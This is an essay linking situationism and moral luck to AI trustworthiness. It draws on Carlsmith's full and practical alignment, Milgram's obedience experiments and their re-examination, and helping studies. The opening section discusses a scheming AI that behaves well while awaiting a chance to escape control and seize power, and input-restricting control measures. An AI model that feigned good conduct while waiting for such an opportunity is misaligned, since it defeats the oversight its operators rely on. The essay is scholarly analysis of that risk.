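# Situationism, moral luck and the trustworthiness of AI in particular circumstances

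## What does it mean to be trustworthy only in some circumstances?

People who behave well in one situation sometimes behave badly in another. Social psychologists have long studied this, most famously in Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, and some philosophers concluded from such work that situations explain and predict conduct better than broad character traits do, a view known as situationism. Separately, philosophers writing about moral luck ask how to judge people who behaved decently but never faced a hard test. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence make a parallel claim about machines, that an AI system need not behave well in every possible situation as long as it behaves well in the situations it will encounter. This standard is attractive because nobody can test a system in every possible situation, but it is an odd one to apply to a person.

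Suppose a bookkeeper has kept a firm's accounts for ten years, and quarterly audits have never found any money missing. She would start stealing, however, if the audits stopped. Her employer, who does not know this, calls her trustworthy, and whether he is right depends on what he means by the word.

### Three claims about a bookkeeper

Here, a situation is everything outside an agent that affects what it does at a given moment. For the bookkeeper, that includes the auditors' visits, the cash in the safe and the colleague who asks for a favour. For an AI system, it consists of the inputs it receives and the options open to it. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain situation, even if that situation never arises. The standard example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is the tendency of a glass to shatter when struck. A glass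 is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. In the same way, the bookkeeper already has the tendency to steal when nobody checks, even if somebody always checks.

Her employer might be claiming any of the following:

- She has behaved well so far.
- She will behave well in the situations she will meet.
- She would behave well in any situation.

The ledgers show only whether she has behaved well so far. She would not behave well in every situation, since that depends on her dispositions, most of which will never show. Whether she will behave well in the situations she meets also depends on what happens to her, in this case whether the firm keeps paying the auditors. If it does, her employer's forecast will come true, even though she would rob him given the chance.

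Anyone who would behave well in every situation will behave well in whichever ones come up, but a person can do the latter and still be disposed to behave badly in other situations. A clean record doesn't guarantee good behavior in the situations that will come up, let alone in all possible ones. Research on AI has the same gap. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) treat alignment (roughly, getting AI systems to do what people actually want) as a question of whether success on the requirements used in training extends to requirements the system has not encountered. They prove results about the requirements that designers have managed to represent, but leave as an open problem when learning will carry over to unseen ones.

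### What the word "trustworthy" adds

If a bookkeeper steals except when she expects an audit, it is unclear whether she is still dishonest when an audit is due. Philosophers have debated a similar question about a fragile glass wrapped in packing material, which will not break when struck. On one view, the glass keeps its disposition to break when struck, and the packing masks it. Choi and Gundersen, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, say instead that the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without packing. Both views agree on what the glass will do. Similarly, we can describe the bookkeeper as dishonest, with the audits masking her dishonesty, or as having a more specific disposition to be honest under audit and to steal otherwise. The second description at least names the situation in which she is honest.

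Her employer's word seems to mean more than that. Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023) say in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation* that most accounts of trustworthiness tie it to a disposition to do what one is supposed to do. In their example, George agrees to look after a dog and manages it only because his parents go to great lengths to make sure he does. The dog comes to no harm, but George is not trustworthy with respect to the dog. The auditors seem to play much the same role as George's parents.

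On the same account, a person can be trustworthy about a particular task even if she would let you down in some situations. Simion and Willard-Kyle also give the example of George, who generally washes the dishes when he should but may fail to when the Eurovision final is on or when he has nearly finished a book. Ann may fail during Eurovision too, but no book would stop her, so she is more trustworthy about dishes than George. How trustworthy someone must be to be called simply "trustworthy" depends on context, and the bar is higher for a restaurant's professional dishwashers than for somebody's teenage children.

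Ann differs from the bookkeeper partly in the number of exceptions and partly because Ann's own disposition gets the dishes done on an ordinary evening. This account is open to some dispute, because Simion and Willard-Kyle measure the strength of a disposition by how likely it is to show itself when the obligation arises "in suitable conditions", and the result depends heavily on which conditions count as suitable. If regular audits are among the suitable conditions for bookkeeping, the bookkeeper scores as well as anyone. *Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion 2024) includes a similar phrase in its account of machines. On that account, because an AI system has a function, it ought to fulfil that function when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody ever installs in a car has violated no obligation.

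Circumstance-relative trustworthiness is trustworthiness claimed only for a stated range of situations. For example, an agent might be described as "honest under quarterly audit". Such a claim can clearly be true only if the agent behaves well within that range. George's case suggests that the source of the good conduct may also matter.

### Full and practical alignment

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) drew a related distinction between misaligned and incompetent behaviour in AI systems. Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that a system's designers did not intend and that comes from problems with its objectives rather than a lack of skill. If a system built to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudges a share price, its designers did not intend the loss. But the behaviour is not misaligned, because the system was trying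 to do what they wanted. Carlsmith likens incompetence to an employee's bad presentation and misalignment to an employee's theft. He admits that he has no rigorous method for telling whether a failure comes from a system's objectives, and says that if necessary one could give up the word "alignment" and talk about unintended behaviour.

Other writers use "aligned" differently. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a usage in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. By that standard, the unlucky stock trader would be misaligned.

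Carlsmith calls a system *fully aligned* if it shows no misaligned behaviour in response to any physically possible input. Physically possible events can be wildly improbable, such as his example of a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a bolt of lightning all hitting a bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond.

The standard applies only to inputs, which Carlsmith defines as information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, such as the text a user gives to a language model (an AI system trained to produce text). Directly altering the system's internal workings does not count. He compares the system to a soldier, whose loyalty need not survive arbitrary kinds of brain surgery. A bribe or a threat tests the soldier's loyalty because he is the one who responds to it, whereas after surgery the one responding may be a different man. Carlsmith concedes that the line between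 giving a system inputs and altering it can be hard to draw. A system can still be fully aligned if people deceive it or it makes a catastrophic mistake, provided that the fault does not lie in its objectives.

A system is *practically aligned* if it shows no misaligned behaviour on any of the inputs it will actually receive. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that this property is relative to a set of inputs, and I think this point matters more than its place in a footnote suggests.

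Two identical copies of an AI system can differ in practical alignment but not in full alignment. For example, two offices might each run a copy that would misbehave on a certain kind of message. If only one office ever receives such a message, its copy is not practically aligned, while the other office's copy is.

Full alignment also guarantees practical alignment, without anyone having to predict or control the system's inputs. For that reason Carlsmith finds full alignment very desirable, and he treats a system that would harm people in some possible circumstances as a warning sign about the whole project. Yet he says that practical alignment is what we ultimately care about. The bookkeeper under permanent audit has the human counterpart of practical alignment but not of full alignment.

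Carlsmith also gives a narrower version of each definition, because he worries mainly about systems that try to gain or keep power in ways their designers did not intend. A system is *fully PS-aligned* (PS stands for "power-seeking") if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input, and *practically PS-aligned* if it does not do so on any input it will actually receive. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of them because of a flaw in its objectives. This behaviour is misaligned and may do harm, but the system is not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted being taken off the grid.

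### The two-part task

Carlsmith divides the work of achieving practical PS-alignment as follows:

1. Designers give the system objectives that lead to no misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs, X.
2. Designers and other decision-makers keep the inputs that the system receives within X.

Let G be the inputs on which the system would behave well, and R the inputs it will receive. Practical alignment requires everything in R to be in G (R ⊆ G). Nobody can list R in advance, and nobody knows the whole of G. So designers pick a set X that they can describe, and try to ensure that the system would behave well on everything in X (X ⊆ G) and will receive only inputs from X (R ⊆ X). Together, these conditions imply R ⊆ G. If either fails, the system may still behave well on everything it receives, but only by luck.

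The larger X is, the less important it is to keep inputs within it. Suppose a firm uses a language model to handle 1,000 messages a month about invoices. The designers have secured good behaviour only on English messages from existing suppliers. These make up 700 of the total, so the firm must keep the other 300 away from the system. If its filter misses one unsuitable message in ten, 30 get through each month, and the firm has no assurance about what the system will do with them. If the designers extend X to new suppliers and foreign languages, so that it covers 950 of the messages, the same filter lets only 5 through. If X covered every physically possible input, which is Carlsmith's limiting case of full PS-alignment, the firm wouldn't need the filter.

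The example makes the filter look better than it is, since a fraudster who studied it could get far more than one message in ten past it. It also shows that the size of X alone is not quite the right measure, because adding a million inputs to X does nothing for the firm if nobody will ever send them.

Keeping a system within X can also mean controlling its options and incentives. Carlsmith describes hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer pays Bob for his work and does not give him access to the company's bank account, and the law gives him reasons not to steal. This arrangement works only while Bob's abilities stay roughly the same. If he were a better hacker, the employer might be wrong about which options he had. The system's inputs may not stay the same either, because the world changes after designers have tested the system, and the system's own actions can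 change it further.

In Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*,

 the same relativity returns in a later form. There he writes that an AI system has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it is in fact exposed to, meaning inputs that open up options for going against human control, and that safety in this sense is relative to an environment and a level of capability. He compares image classifiers, which specially constructed pictures can fool although they would not fool a person, and which may be reliable enough for real use anyway. The trouble with dangerous inputs is that nobody can try them out cheaply. As he points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, there is no safe and direct way to test whether a system would turn down a real chance to escape control, because the test consists in giving it the chance.

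Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), which also focuses on practical PS-alignment, considers a system that performs well while it waits for an opportunity to escape and seize power. One of the tools he lists is to prevent its escape and keep benefiting from its good work. If the opportunity never comes, the system could count as practically PS-aligned under the definitions above, at least if its good performance is not already a bid for power. Its position would be much like the bookkeeper's, and most people would hesitate to call either of them trustworthy.

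### Why the human evidence matters

Researchers have studied conduct across different situations for longer in people than in any other agent, and human institutions already depend on keeping imperfectly honest people within limits. Psychologists such as Milgram have deliberately changed the situation and counted how many people still behaved well. Their findings are evidence about how far conduct depends on the situation. If small, unremarkable changes can alter conduct, a set like X will be hard to describe, because nobody will know in advance which differences between situations matter.

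Another question is how far to trust someone whose good conduct depends on her circumstances. A person who would fail in a situation that never arises has done nothing wrong, and philosophers of moral luck disagree about whether what she would have done should count against her. But they have mostly been concerned with blame and credit. An employer deciding whether to cancel audits needs to predict how employees will act without them, and it takes further argument to show that the philosophers' answers would help him.

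## What did the obedience experiments find, and what survives re-examination?

Between August 1961 and May 1962, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram tested 780 members of the public in 23 versions of an experiment in which an authority figure told them to give another person electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the participants were supposed to think they were real. In the best-known version, about two in three participants went on to the highest shock, but across all the versions the proportion ranged from zero to 37 in 40.

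### The procedure

Milgram first published a version of his experiment in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). He recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50, through a newspaper advertisement and letters, for what he called a study of memory and learning. They included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each man received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened after he arrived.

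At the laboratory he met two other men. One, in a grey technician's coat, introduced himself as the experimenter, though he was a high-school biology teacher. The other, a likeable accountant of 47, seemed to be a second volunteer but worked for Milgram. The experimenter explained that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning. He had the volunteer and the accountant draw slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the real volunteer always got that role.

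The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist, and told him that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage. The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, which went from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Their labels ranged from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". To convince the teacher that the machine worked, the experimenter gave him a real 45-volt shock.

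The teacher then read out pairs of words and tested the learner on them. After each mistake, the teacher had to announce the voltage and give a shock one step stronger than the last. The learner gave answers from a fixed schedule, about three wrong for every right one. He made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing from him. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

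When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used these prompts, moving down the list only if the previous one failed:

1. a polite request to continue
2. a reminder that the experiment needed him to carry on
3. a firmer claim that carrying on was essential
4. an order to go on, because he had "no other choice"

If the teacher still refused after the fourth prompt, the session ended. Milgram classed anyone who stopped before 450 volts as defiant and everyone else as obedient.

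Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 men went to 450. Five of the other 14 refused to go beyond 300 volts, four more stopped after one further shock, and the last gave up at 375. Many of the men who continued were in obvious distress. They sweated, trembled and groaned, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. When Milgram described the experiment to 14 Yale psychology students, they predicted on average that 1.2% of people would go to the end, and the highest guess was 3%.

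### What moved the rate

In most of the later versions the learner also shouted through the wall, with his first vehement protest at 150 volts. *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) reports where people stopped in one such version, which served as a baseline. The protests brought some refusals forward, with six people stopping at 150 volts, where nobody in the 1963 study had stopped, but 26 of the 40 again went to the end.

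The table below shows the most relevant versions of the experiment. Some of the counts come from Milgram's two articles, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compiled the rest from his data.

| Arrangement | Participants | Reached 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner pounds on the wall (the 1963 study) | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Learner shouts from the next room | 40 | 25 | 62.5% |
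| Learner in the same room | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Someone else gives the shocks | 40 | 37 | 92.5% |
| Experimenter leaves and can be telephoned | 40 | 9 | 22.5% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 40 | 15 | 37.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree (second part only) | 20 | 4 | 20% |
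| Two other teachers refuse | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Two other teachers obey | 40 | 29 | 72.5% |
| Learner mentions heart trouble, at Yale | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| The same, with different actors | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| The same, in a shabby office in Bridgeport | 40 | 19 | 47.5% |
| All participants are women | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |

Fewer people finished when the learner was closer to them. The number fell from 25 of 40 with the learner behind a wall to 16 with him in the same room, and to 12 when the participant had to hold the learner's hand on the plate. It rose to 37 when the participant only read out the words and another person worked the switches.

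The experimenter's presence mattered too. Only nine people finished after he said he had been called away and left a telephone number. Milgram also tried two experimenters, one telling the participant to stop and the other telling him to continue. Scientific American puts the number who reached 450 volts at zero, while Haslam and colleagues count 4 out of 20. The counts probably differ because the session had two parts. The first ended at 150 volts, and Haslam and colleagues used the second, in which participants could continue to 450.

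Milgram got one of the largest drops in obedience by adding two more teachers, both secretly working for him. One quit after the 150-volt shock and the other after 210 volts, leaving the participant to carry on alone. Only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in the baseline (p < .001). Of the 36 who defied the experimenter, 27 said afterwards that they would have stopped without the others' example. Many of them were probably wrong, since only 14 of 40 had stopped in the baseline.

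The prestige of the site is a weaker case, although textbooks often mention it. Milgram rented an office in Bridgeport, an industrial city, and removed any visible connection with Yale. Nineteen of 40 people went to the end there, compared with 26 at Yale under the same script. But when Milgram ran that script at Yale with different actors, the number was 20. With groups of 40, a gap of six or seven people can easily arise by chance. Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 of the 23 versions together and found eight features that independently predicted whether people would finish:

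- whether the experimenter gave explicit orders to increase the shocks;
- whether he was a recognised researcher or only another apparent volunteer;
- whether his orders were consistent;
- whether he stayed in the room;
- whether other teachers refused;
- how close the learner was;
- whether the participant knew the learner;
- whether the participant gave the shocks personally.

The site was not among them. This analysis has its own weakness, because several of the features appear in only one version, where their effects can't be separated from those of anything else peculiar to it.

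Two other results count against the idea that the participants simply took the chance to hurt somebody. When Milgram let them choose the shock level, only one in 40 went to the maximum. In another version, the experimenter told the participant to stop while the learner urged him to go on, and all 20 participants stopped.

Across the 21 versions, 43.6% of people reached 450 volts. This average depends on which versions Milgram chose to run, so it isn't a true rate of obedience and doesn't show that the famous 65% is an exaggeration. If he had run the version with defiant peers five times, the average would have been lower, even if people behaved the same way in each version.

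### Later replications

Psychologists can no longer easily run the full procedure, because ethics committees would object to the distress it causes volunteers. Jerry Burger found a partial way round this in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). He screened out volunteers whom the experience might harm, told the rest several times that they could leave and keep their money, and ended every session at 150 volts, just after the learner's first loud demand to be let out. In his main version, 28 of 40 people were ready to continue past that point, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's baseline.

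Burger chose 150 volts because 26 of the 33 people (79%) who went past it in Milgram's study continued to 450 volts. If the same share of Burger's participants who went past 150 volts had continued, about 22 of his 40 would have reached 450. This is a guess, because he never asked anyone to give those shocks, and his screening may have removed some of the people most likely to refuse or to obey.

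Burger also tested the effect of a defiant peer. A confederate refused to go on at 90 volts, and the real participant then had to take over. Nineteen of 30 participants were still willing to continue past 150 volts, a slightly lower share than the 28 of 40 in his main version. Milgram had used two defiant peers, and both quit after the learner had started protesting, so the two results could both be right. But Burger's result suggests that one colleague's early refusal may reduce obedience far less than Milgram's result would lead one to expect.

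*Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017), a Polish study by Dariusz Doliński and colleagues, used a machine with only ten switches. Of the 80 participants, half of them women, 72 (90%) pressed the tenth switch. In Milgram's baseline, 39 of 40 people pressed the tenth switch, which was the 150-volt one, so the Polish rate is a little lower than his. People sometimes compare the 90% with Milgram's 65% instead, which makes it look as though obedience has risen.

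Other researchers have also varied Milgram's setup. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, describes an experiment in which people were just as likely to follow harmful orders from a woman as from a man. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* found that people may obey less when they have taught the learner as well as tested him. This fits Milgram's finding that a closer connection with the learner makes people less willing to continue.

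### Did participants believe in the shocks?

If participants guessed that the learner was unharmed, their continuing to 450 volts is weak evidence that they were willing to hurt anyone. Milgram maintained that nearly all of them believed the shocks were real. In the 1963 study, he asked the men afterwards to rate how painful the last few shocks had been for the learner on a 14-point scale, and their answers averaged 13.42. But the question presupposed that the learner had received shocks, and a man who doubted this might have given the answer he thought the experimenter wanted.

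Later work on Milgram's archive at Yale has made his account harder to accept. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) reports on one such study. Gina Perry, who also worked on *Meta-Milgram*, re-examined unpublished data and told PsyPost that people who thought the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter (*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims*, 2019). She concludes that many refused in order to spare the learner.

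On that evidence, the 65% overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. The size of the overstatement is hard to estimate, because anyone who had gone up to 450 volts had a strong motive to say afterwards that he had suspected a trick. Participants' sweating and trembling, at least in the 1963 study, are also hard to reconcile with the idea that most of them saw through the story.

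Doubt about the shocks may also explain part of the difference between versions. Participants who could see the learner flinch had better reason to believe he was in pain than those who heard noises through a wall, so some of the fall from 25 people to 16 might reflect stronger belief as well as greater sympathy. This explanation works less well for the version with defiant peers, because the learner was still in the next room, although seeing two colleagues walk out in protest might also have made the danger seem more real.

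Experimenters can remove doubts about whether participants believe the shocks are real by using real shocks. In 2021, *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* set out a method with no cover story, in which participants give electric shocks to another person. But these shocks have to be mild enough for an ethics committee to allow, which makes the orders easier to follow.

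### Departures from the script

Milgram's reports describe a standard procedure with four fixed prompts, but Perry (2019) lists archival studies that cast doubt on them. Some found that the protocol was not standardised in practice, and others found unreported data and misrepresented results. Milgram's 1974 book covered only 18 of the 23 versions. Haslam and colleagues surveyed ten social psychology textbooks and found nine versions missing from all of them. The review *Manufacturing Pessimism* grants that the studies show the influence of situations, but argues that Milgram reported them selectively to support a gloomy view of human nature.

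Improvisation by the experimenter is a serious problem for the figure of 26 in 40. If he pushed some people harder than others, the rate partly measures how long he was willing to argue. Comparisons between versions of the experiment are somewhat less affected, unless he also pushed harder in some versions than in others. That possibility makes small differences, such as the one between Yale and Bridgeport, worthless, but it would take very uneven pushing to reduce 26 people to 4.

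### Obedience or commitment to science?

Milgram thought that his participants had entered an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of somebody else's will and no longer feel responsible for what they do. Their distress does not fit this explanation well. As FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* points out, many participants also tried to help the learner by stressing the right answer or saying it more loudly, which they would have had no reason to do if they no longer felt responsible.

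The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher offer a different account, which they call engaged followership. They argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed they were contributing to a worthwhile cause, science, and that those who came to identify with the learner refused.

Critics of the view that participants were obeying orders cite the experimenter's prompts as evidence. The second prompt appeals to the needs of the experiment, and only the fourth is a plain order. If people were obeying orders, the fourth should have worked best. But Robbins's *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* relays Haslam and Reicher's observation that no participant continued after hearing it. FORRT describes a 2011 analysis by Burger and colleagues in which compliance fell as the prompts became more forceful.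 According to Kaposi's *‘Please continue’*, participants quit as soon as they felt the experimenter was being rude.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experimenter always used the prompts in the same order. Participants heard the fourth prompt only if they had already resisted three times, and by then they were likely to stop no matter what the experimenter said next.

Reicher and Haslam, with Joanne Smith, also tested their account by asking social psychologists and students to judge how far a participant in each of 15 versions of the experiment would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. More people had gone to the end in the versions where the judges expected more identification with the experimenter. But the judges were outsiders making their estimates decades later, and nobody had measured how far the participants identified with anyone. The social psychologists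 also probably knew many of the results already.

The two accounts lead to different predictions. If people simply obey authority, any official with a confident manner should be able to get them to follow a harmful order. If they follow a cause they respect, they might refuse the same order from someone whose purpose meant nothing to them. The results from the Bridgeport office don't help decide between the accounts, because the experimenter there still claimed to be doing research.

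### The audio recordings

A recent study of the session recordings makes trouble for both accounts. In "From legitimate to illegitimate violence" (2026), which appeared in the journal *Political Psychology*, David Kaposi and David Sumeghy asked whether obedient participants had in fact followed the experimenter's instructions. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, sets out what they did. They took 136 complete recordings from four versions close to the baseline and checked every shock against the five steps the teacher was supposed to follow:

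1. Read out the test question.
2. Say whether the answer was right or wrong.
3. Announce the voltage.
4. Give the shock.
5. Read out the correct answer.

Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation whenever a participant left out a step or carried it out in a way that defeated its purpose. No obedient participant followed the whole procedure. On average, obedient participants broke the rules in 48.4% of their shock sequences, while those who eventually refused broke them in 30.6% of their sequences before they quit. Robbins notes that seven of those who refused had committed no violations before quitting.

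The two averages are not quite comparable. Both groups committed more violations once the learner began to protest, and violations stayed common after he fell silent. Obedient participants completed all of these later stages, so they spent more of their time in them. A better comparison is how often participants read the next question aloud while the learner was still shouting, so that he could not hear it and was bound to fail. Obedient participants did this in 28.7% of the sequences with protests and the others in 9.4%. The obedient group did it more often at every protest, so the difference is not merely a result of staying longer.

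Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the learning experiment had largely broken down by the later stages, leaving violence without its official justification. The experimenter rarely corrected violations of the procedure. In their view, participants took his silence to mean that the shocks were what mattered, and it may have worked as a form of coercion.

The recordings fit poorly with engaged followership, since a person who went on for the sake of science would presumably have wanted the learner to hear the questions. They do not refute it, because a participant might have believed in the experiment and still rushed through the steps out of fear and a wish for it to be over. As Petrova notes, the recordings show what people said and did, but not whether the cause was stress, forgetfulness or a deliberate way of coping. The experimenter's silence might also matter for predicting conduct, but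 Milgram never varied it and hardly anyone noticed it for sixty years.

### The Stanford prison experiment

Popular accounts often pair Milgram's work with the Stanford prison experiment of 1971. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned about two dozen young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a university basement. He planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped it after six days because some guards were abusing the prisoners. Zimbardo presented the abuse as what happens when ordinary people take on such roles, even when nobody tells them to be cruel.

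*Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Le Texier, 2019) uses the experiment's archive to show that Zimbardo's team briefed the guards on how to treat the prisoners and on what the experiment was meant to show. On one recording, the student who acted as warden presses a reluctant guard to be tougher. So the guards' behaviour can't be put down to the uniform and the role alone. Because there was no second prison with uncoached guards, the experiment can't separate the effect of the situation from the effect of the coaching, and it is now weak evidence about either.

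### What is left

The comparisons between versions of Milgram's experiment have held up better than his famous figure or his explanation of it. Some participants doubted that the shocks were real, and the experimenter didn't follow the script consistently, so it is unsafe to say that 65% of people would hurt a stranger on command. But across the 21 versions that Haslam and colleagues analysed, the proportion who continued to the end still ranged from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40. It depended on who gave the shocks, where the learner sat, whether the experimenter stayed and what other people did, so a claim about how many people obey harmful orders means little without a description of the arrangement.

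In every version of the experiment, at least some people stopped before 450 volts. Three of the 40 participants did so even when someone else was working the switches.

Milgram used new participants for each version, so the experiments can't show how much any one person's conduct would have changed between versions. The four who went all the way to 450 volts after both their colleagues had walked out might have done so in nearly any version, and the three who broke off even though someone else was giving the shocks might have broken off in nearly all of them. The totals could be the same if each person had a fixed breaking point that varied from person to person. Whether the results count against stable character is therefore disputed, and researchers would need to follow the same people from one situation to another to settle it.

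## Do small changes of situation show that people lack stable character?

*Studies in Deceit* (1928) reports the best-known attempt to follow the same people from one situation to another. In the 1920s, decades before Milgram's experiments, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal.

### Children who cheated on one test and not on another

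Researchers gave children chances to be dishonest that looked safe, such as copying from an answer key or pocketing some coins. The children did not know that the researchers could find out. According to Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, the main finding was that a person who was honest in one situation was not particularly likely to be honest in the next. The correlation between one kind of test and another averaged only about 0.2.

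A correlation of 0 would mean that a child's conduct on one test was no help in predicting her conduct on another, and a correlation of 1 would mean that the prediction was always right. Suppose that half the children cheat on each of two tests. If the correlation is 0.2, 60% of those who cheated on the first test will cheat on the second, compared with 40% of those who were honest on the first. A teacher who expected each child to behave the same way on both tests would do better than chance, but she would still be wrong about 40% of the children. The children were more consistent when both tests offered the same kind of temptation, such as a chance to copy from an answer key.

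How closely adults watched also mattered. Time magazine reported on a talk in which May described tests of 245 children at a Manhattan public school. When teachers watched so closely that cheating was almost impossible, 3% of the children cheated. More cheated when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

A dishonest child has an obvious reason to behave differently when the teacher is absent. The experiments philosophers cite most often involve changes that seem much less important.

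### Dimes, deadlines and lawnmowers

In 1972, the psychologists Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers and left it empty for others. As each caller left the booth, a woman working for the researchers dropped a folder of papers in front of them. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) gives the counts, which the table below shows with those from three other experiments. The seminarians' counts are calculated from the percentages that Darley and Batson published.

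| Situation | Helped or raised the alarm |
|---|---|
| Caller finds a dime | 14 of 16 |
| Caller finds no dime | 1 of 25 |
| Seminarian has time to spare | 5 of 8 |
| Seminarian is on time | 10 of 22 |
| Seminarian is late | 1 of 10 |
| Man with his arm in a cast drops books on a quiet street | 16 of 20 |
| The same man drops books near a roaring lawnmower | 3 of 20 |
| Man without a cast drops books on a quiet street | 4 of 20 |
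| The same man drops books near a roaring lawnmower | 2 of 20 |
| Student alone in a room that fills with smoke | 18 of 24 |
| Student with two people who ignore the smoke | 1 of 10 |

The dime result is often misquoted. Tully writes in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics* that people who found a dime were 84% more likely to help. But 88% of people who found a dime helped, compared with 4% of those who didn't. That is a difference of 84 percentage points, and it means the people who found a dime were about 22 times as likely to help.

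An effect of that size from ten cents should make anyone suspicious, especially with only 41 callers. Other researchers soon had trouble finding anything like it. *Feeling Good and Helping* (1973) reports two field studies in which people who had received a small unearned reward were no more helpful afterwards. Isen and Levin had also run a follow-up experiment in which the caller came across a lost letter. FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* records one replication of it, which failed. In that study, Weyant and Clark's *Dimes and Helping* (1976), people who had found a dime posted the letter no more often than others. A theory of character shouldn't rest on the 1972 counts, although this failure doesn't directly contradict them, because posting a letter is a different task from helping with dropped papers.

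Darley and Batson's experiment was also small. They told 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and walk to another building to record it. Some were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates, and the rest about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded man whom a priest has passed by. An assistant told each student that he was early, on time or late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

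Only one of the ten late students offered any help. The effect of hurry was statistically significant (p < .05), but the figure of 10% is very rough, since two more helpers would have tripled it. Some students hurried past the man on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan. Of the 19 students who were to talk about the parable, 10 helped, compared with 6 of the other 21. This difference was not significant, but an experiment with 40 people could easily miss a real effect of that size, so the result does not establish that the parable made no difference, as popular accounts often say.

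*Environmental Noise Level as a Determinant of Helping Behavior* (Kenneth Mathews and Lance Canon, 1975) describes a field experiment on 80 men walking alone down a residential street. A man carrying two boxes of books from a car dropped several books on the pavement. He wore a cast from wrist to shoulder for half of the passers-by, and within each half, a lawnmower without a muffler was running nearby half the time. The cast raised the number of helpers from 4 to 16 when the mower was off, but only from 2 to 3 when it was running.

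Mathews and Canon think that loud noise narrows people's attention, so they miss signs that somebody needs help. The men might instead have wanted to get away from the mower. To rule this out, Mathews and Canon cite their laboratory experiment, in which a man dropped papers in a waiting room and helping him would not have kept anyone in the noise longer. Thirteen of 18 people helped when the room was quiet, 10 of 15 with moderate noise and 7 of 19 with loud noise. The trend was statistically significant, but the overall comparison of the three groups narrowly missed significance. Neither experiment measured what the men had noticed, so the explanation remains a guess.

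The smoke experiment belongs to a series by Bibb Latané and John Darley on how the presence of other people affects helping. Doris describes it in *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character* (2002). In another experiment, students heard someone on an intercom apparently having a seizure. Everyone who thought they were the only listener tried to help, compared with 62% of those who thought several others could hear him too.

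### Street fights and lost wallets

Bystanders look much better in camera footage of real incidents. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues studied recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

A victim can be fairly sure that someone in a crowd will help, even if each person is less likely to act there than when alone. If each of five bystanders has a 40% chance of intervening and they decide independently, no particular bystander is dependable, but the chance that at least one will intervene is 92%.

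In the laboratory, however, people did not decide independently. Latané and Judith Rodin had students overhear a woman apparently falling and crying out in pain. Seventy per cent of students who were alone offered help. If students in pairs had decided independently, at least one would have been expected to help in 91% of pairs, but this happened in only 40%. Doris suggests that people took one another's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. People are less likely to make that mistake about a street fight.

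*Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (Alain Cohn and colleagues, 2019) provides similar evidence about honesty. Research assistants handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, museums and other places in 40 countries. Each wallet was transparent and contained the owner's contact details. Staff contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those containing about $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also used wallets containing about $94, and staff contacted the owners of 72% of those.

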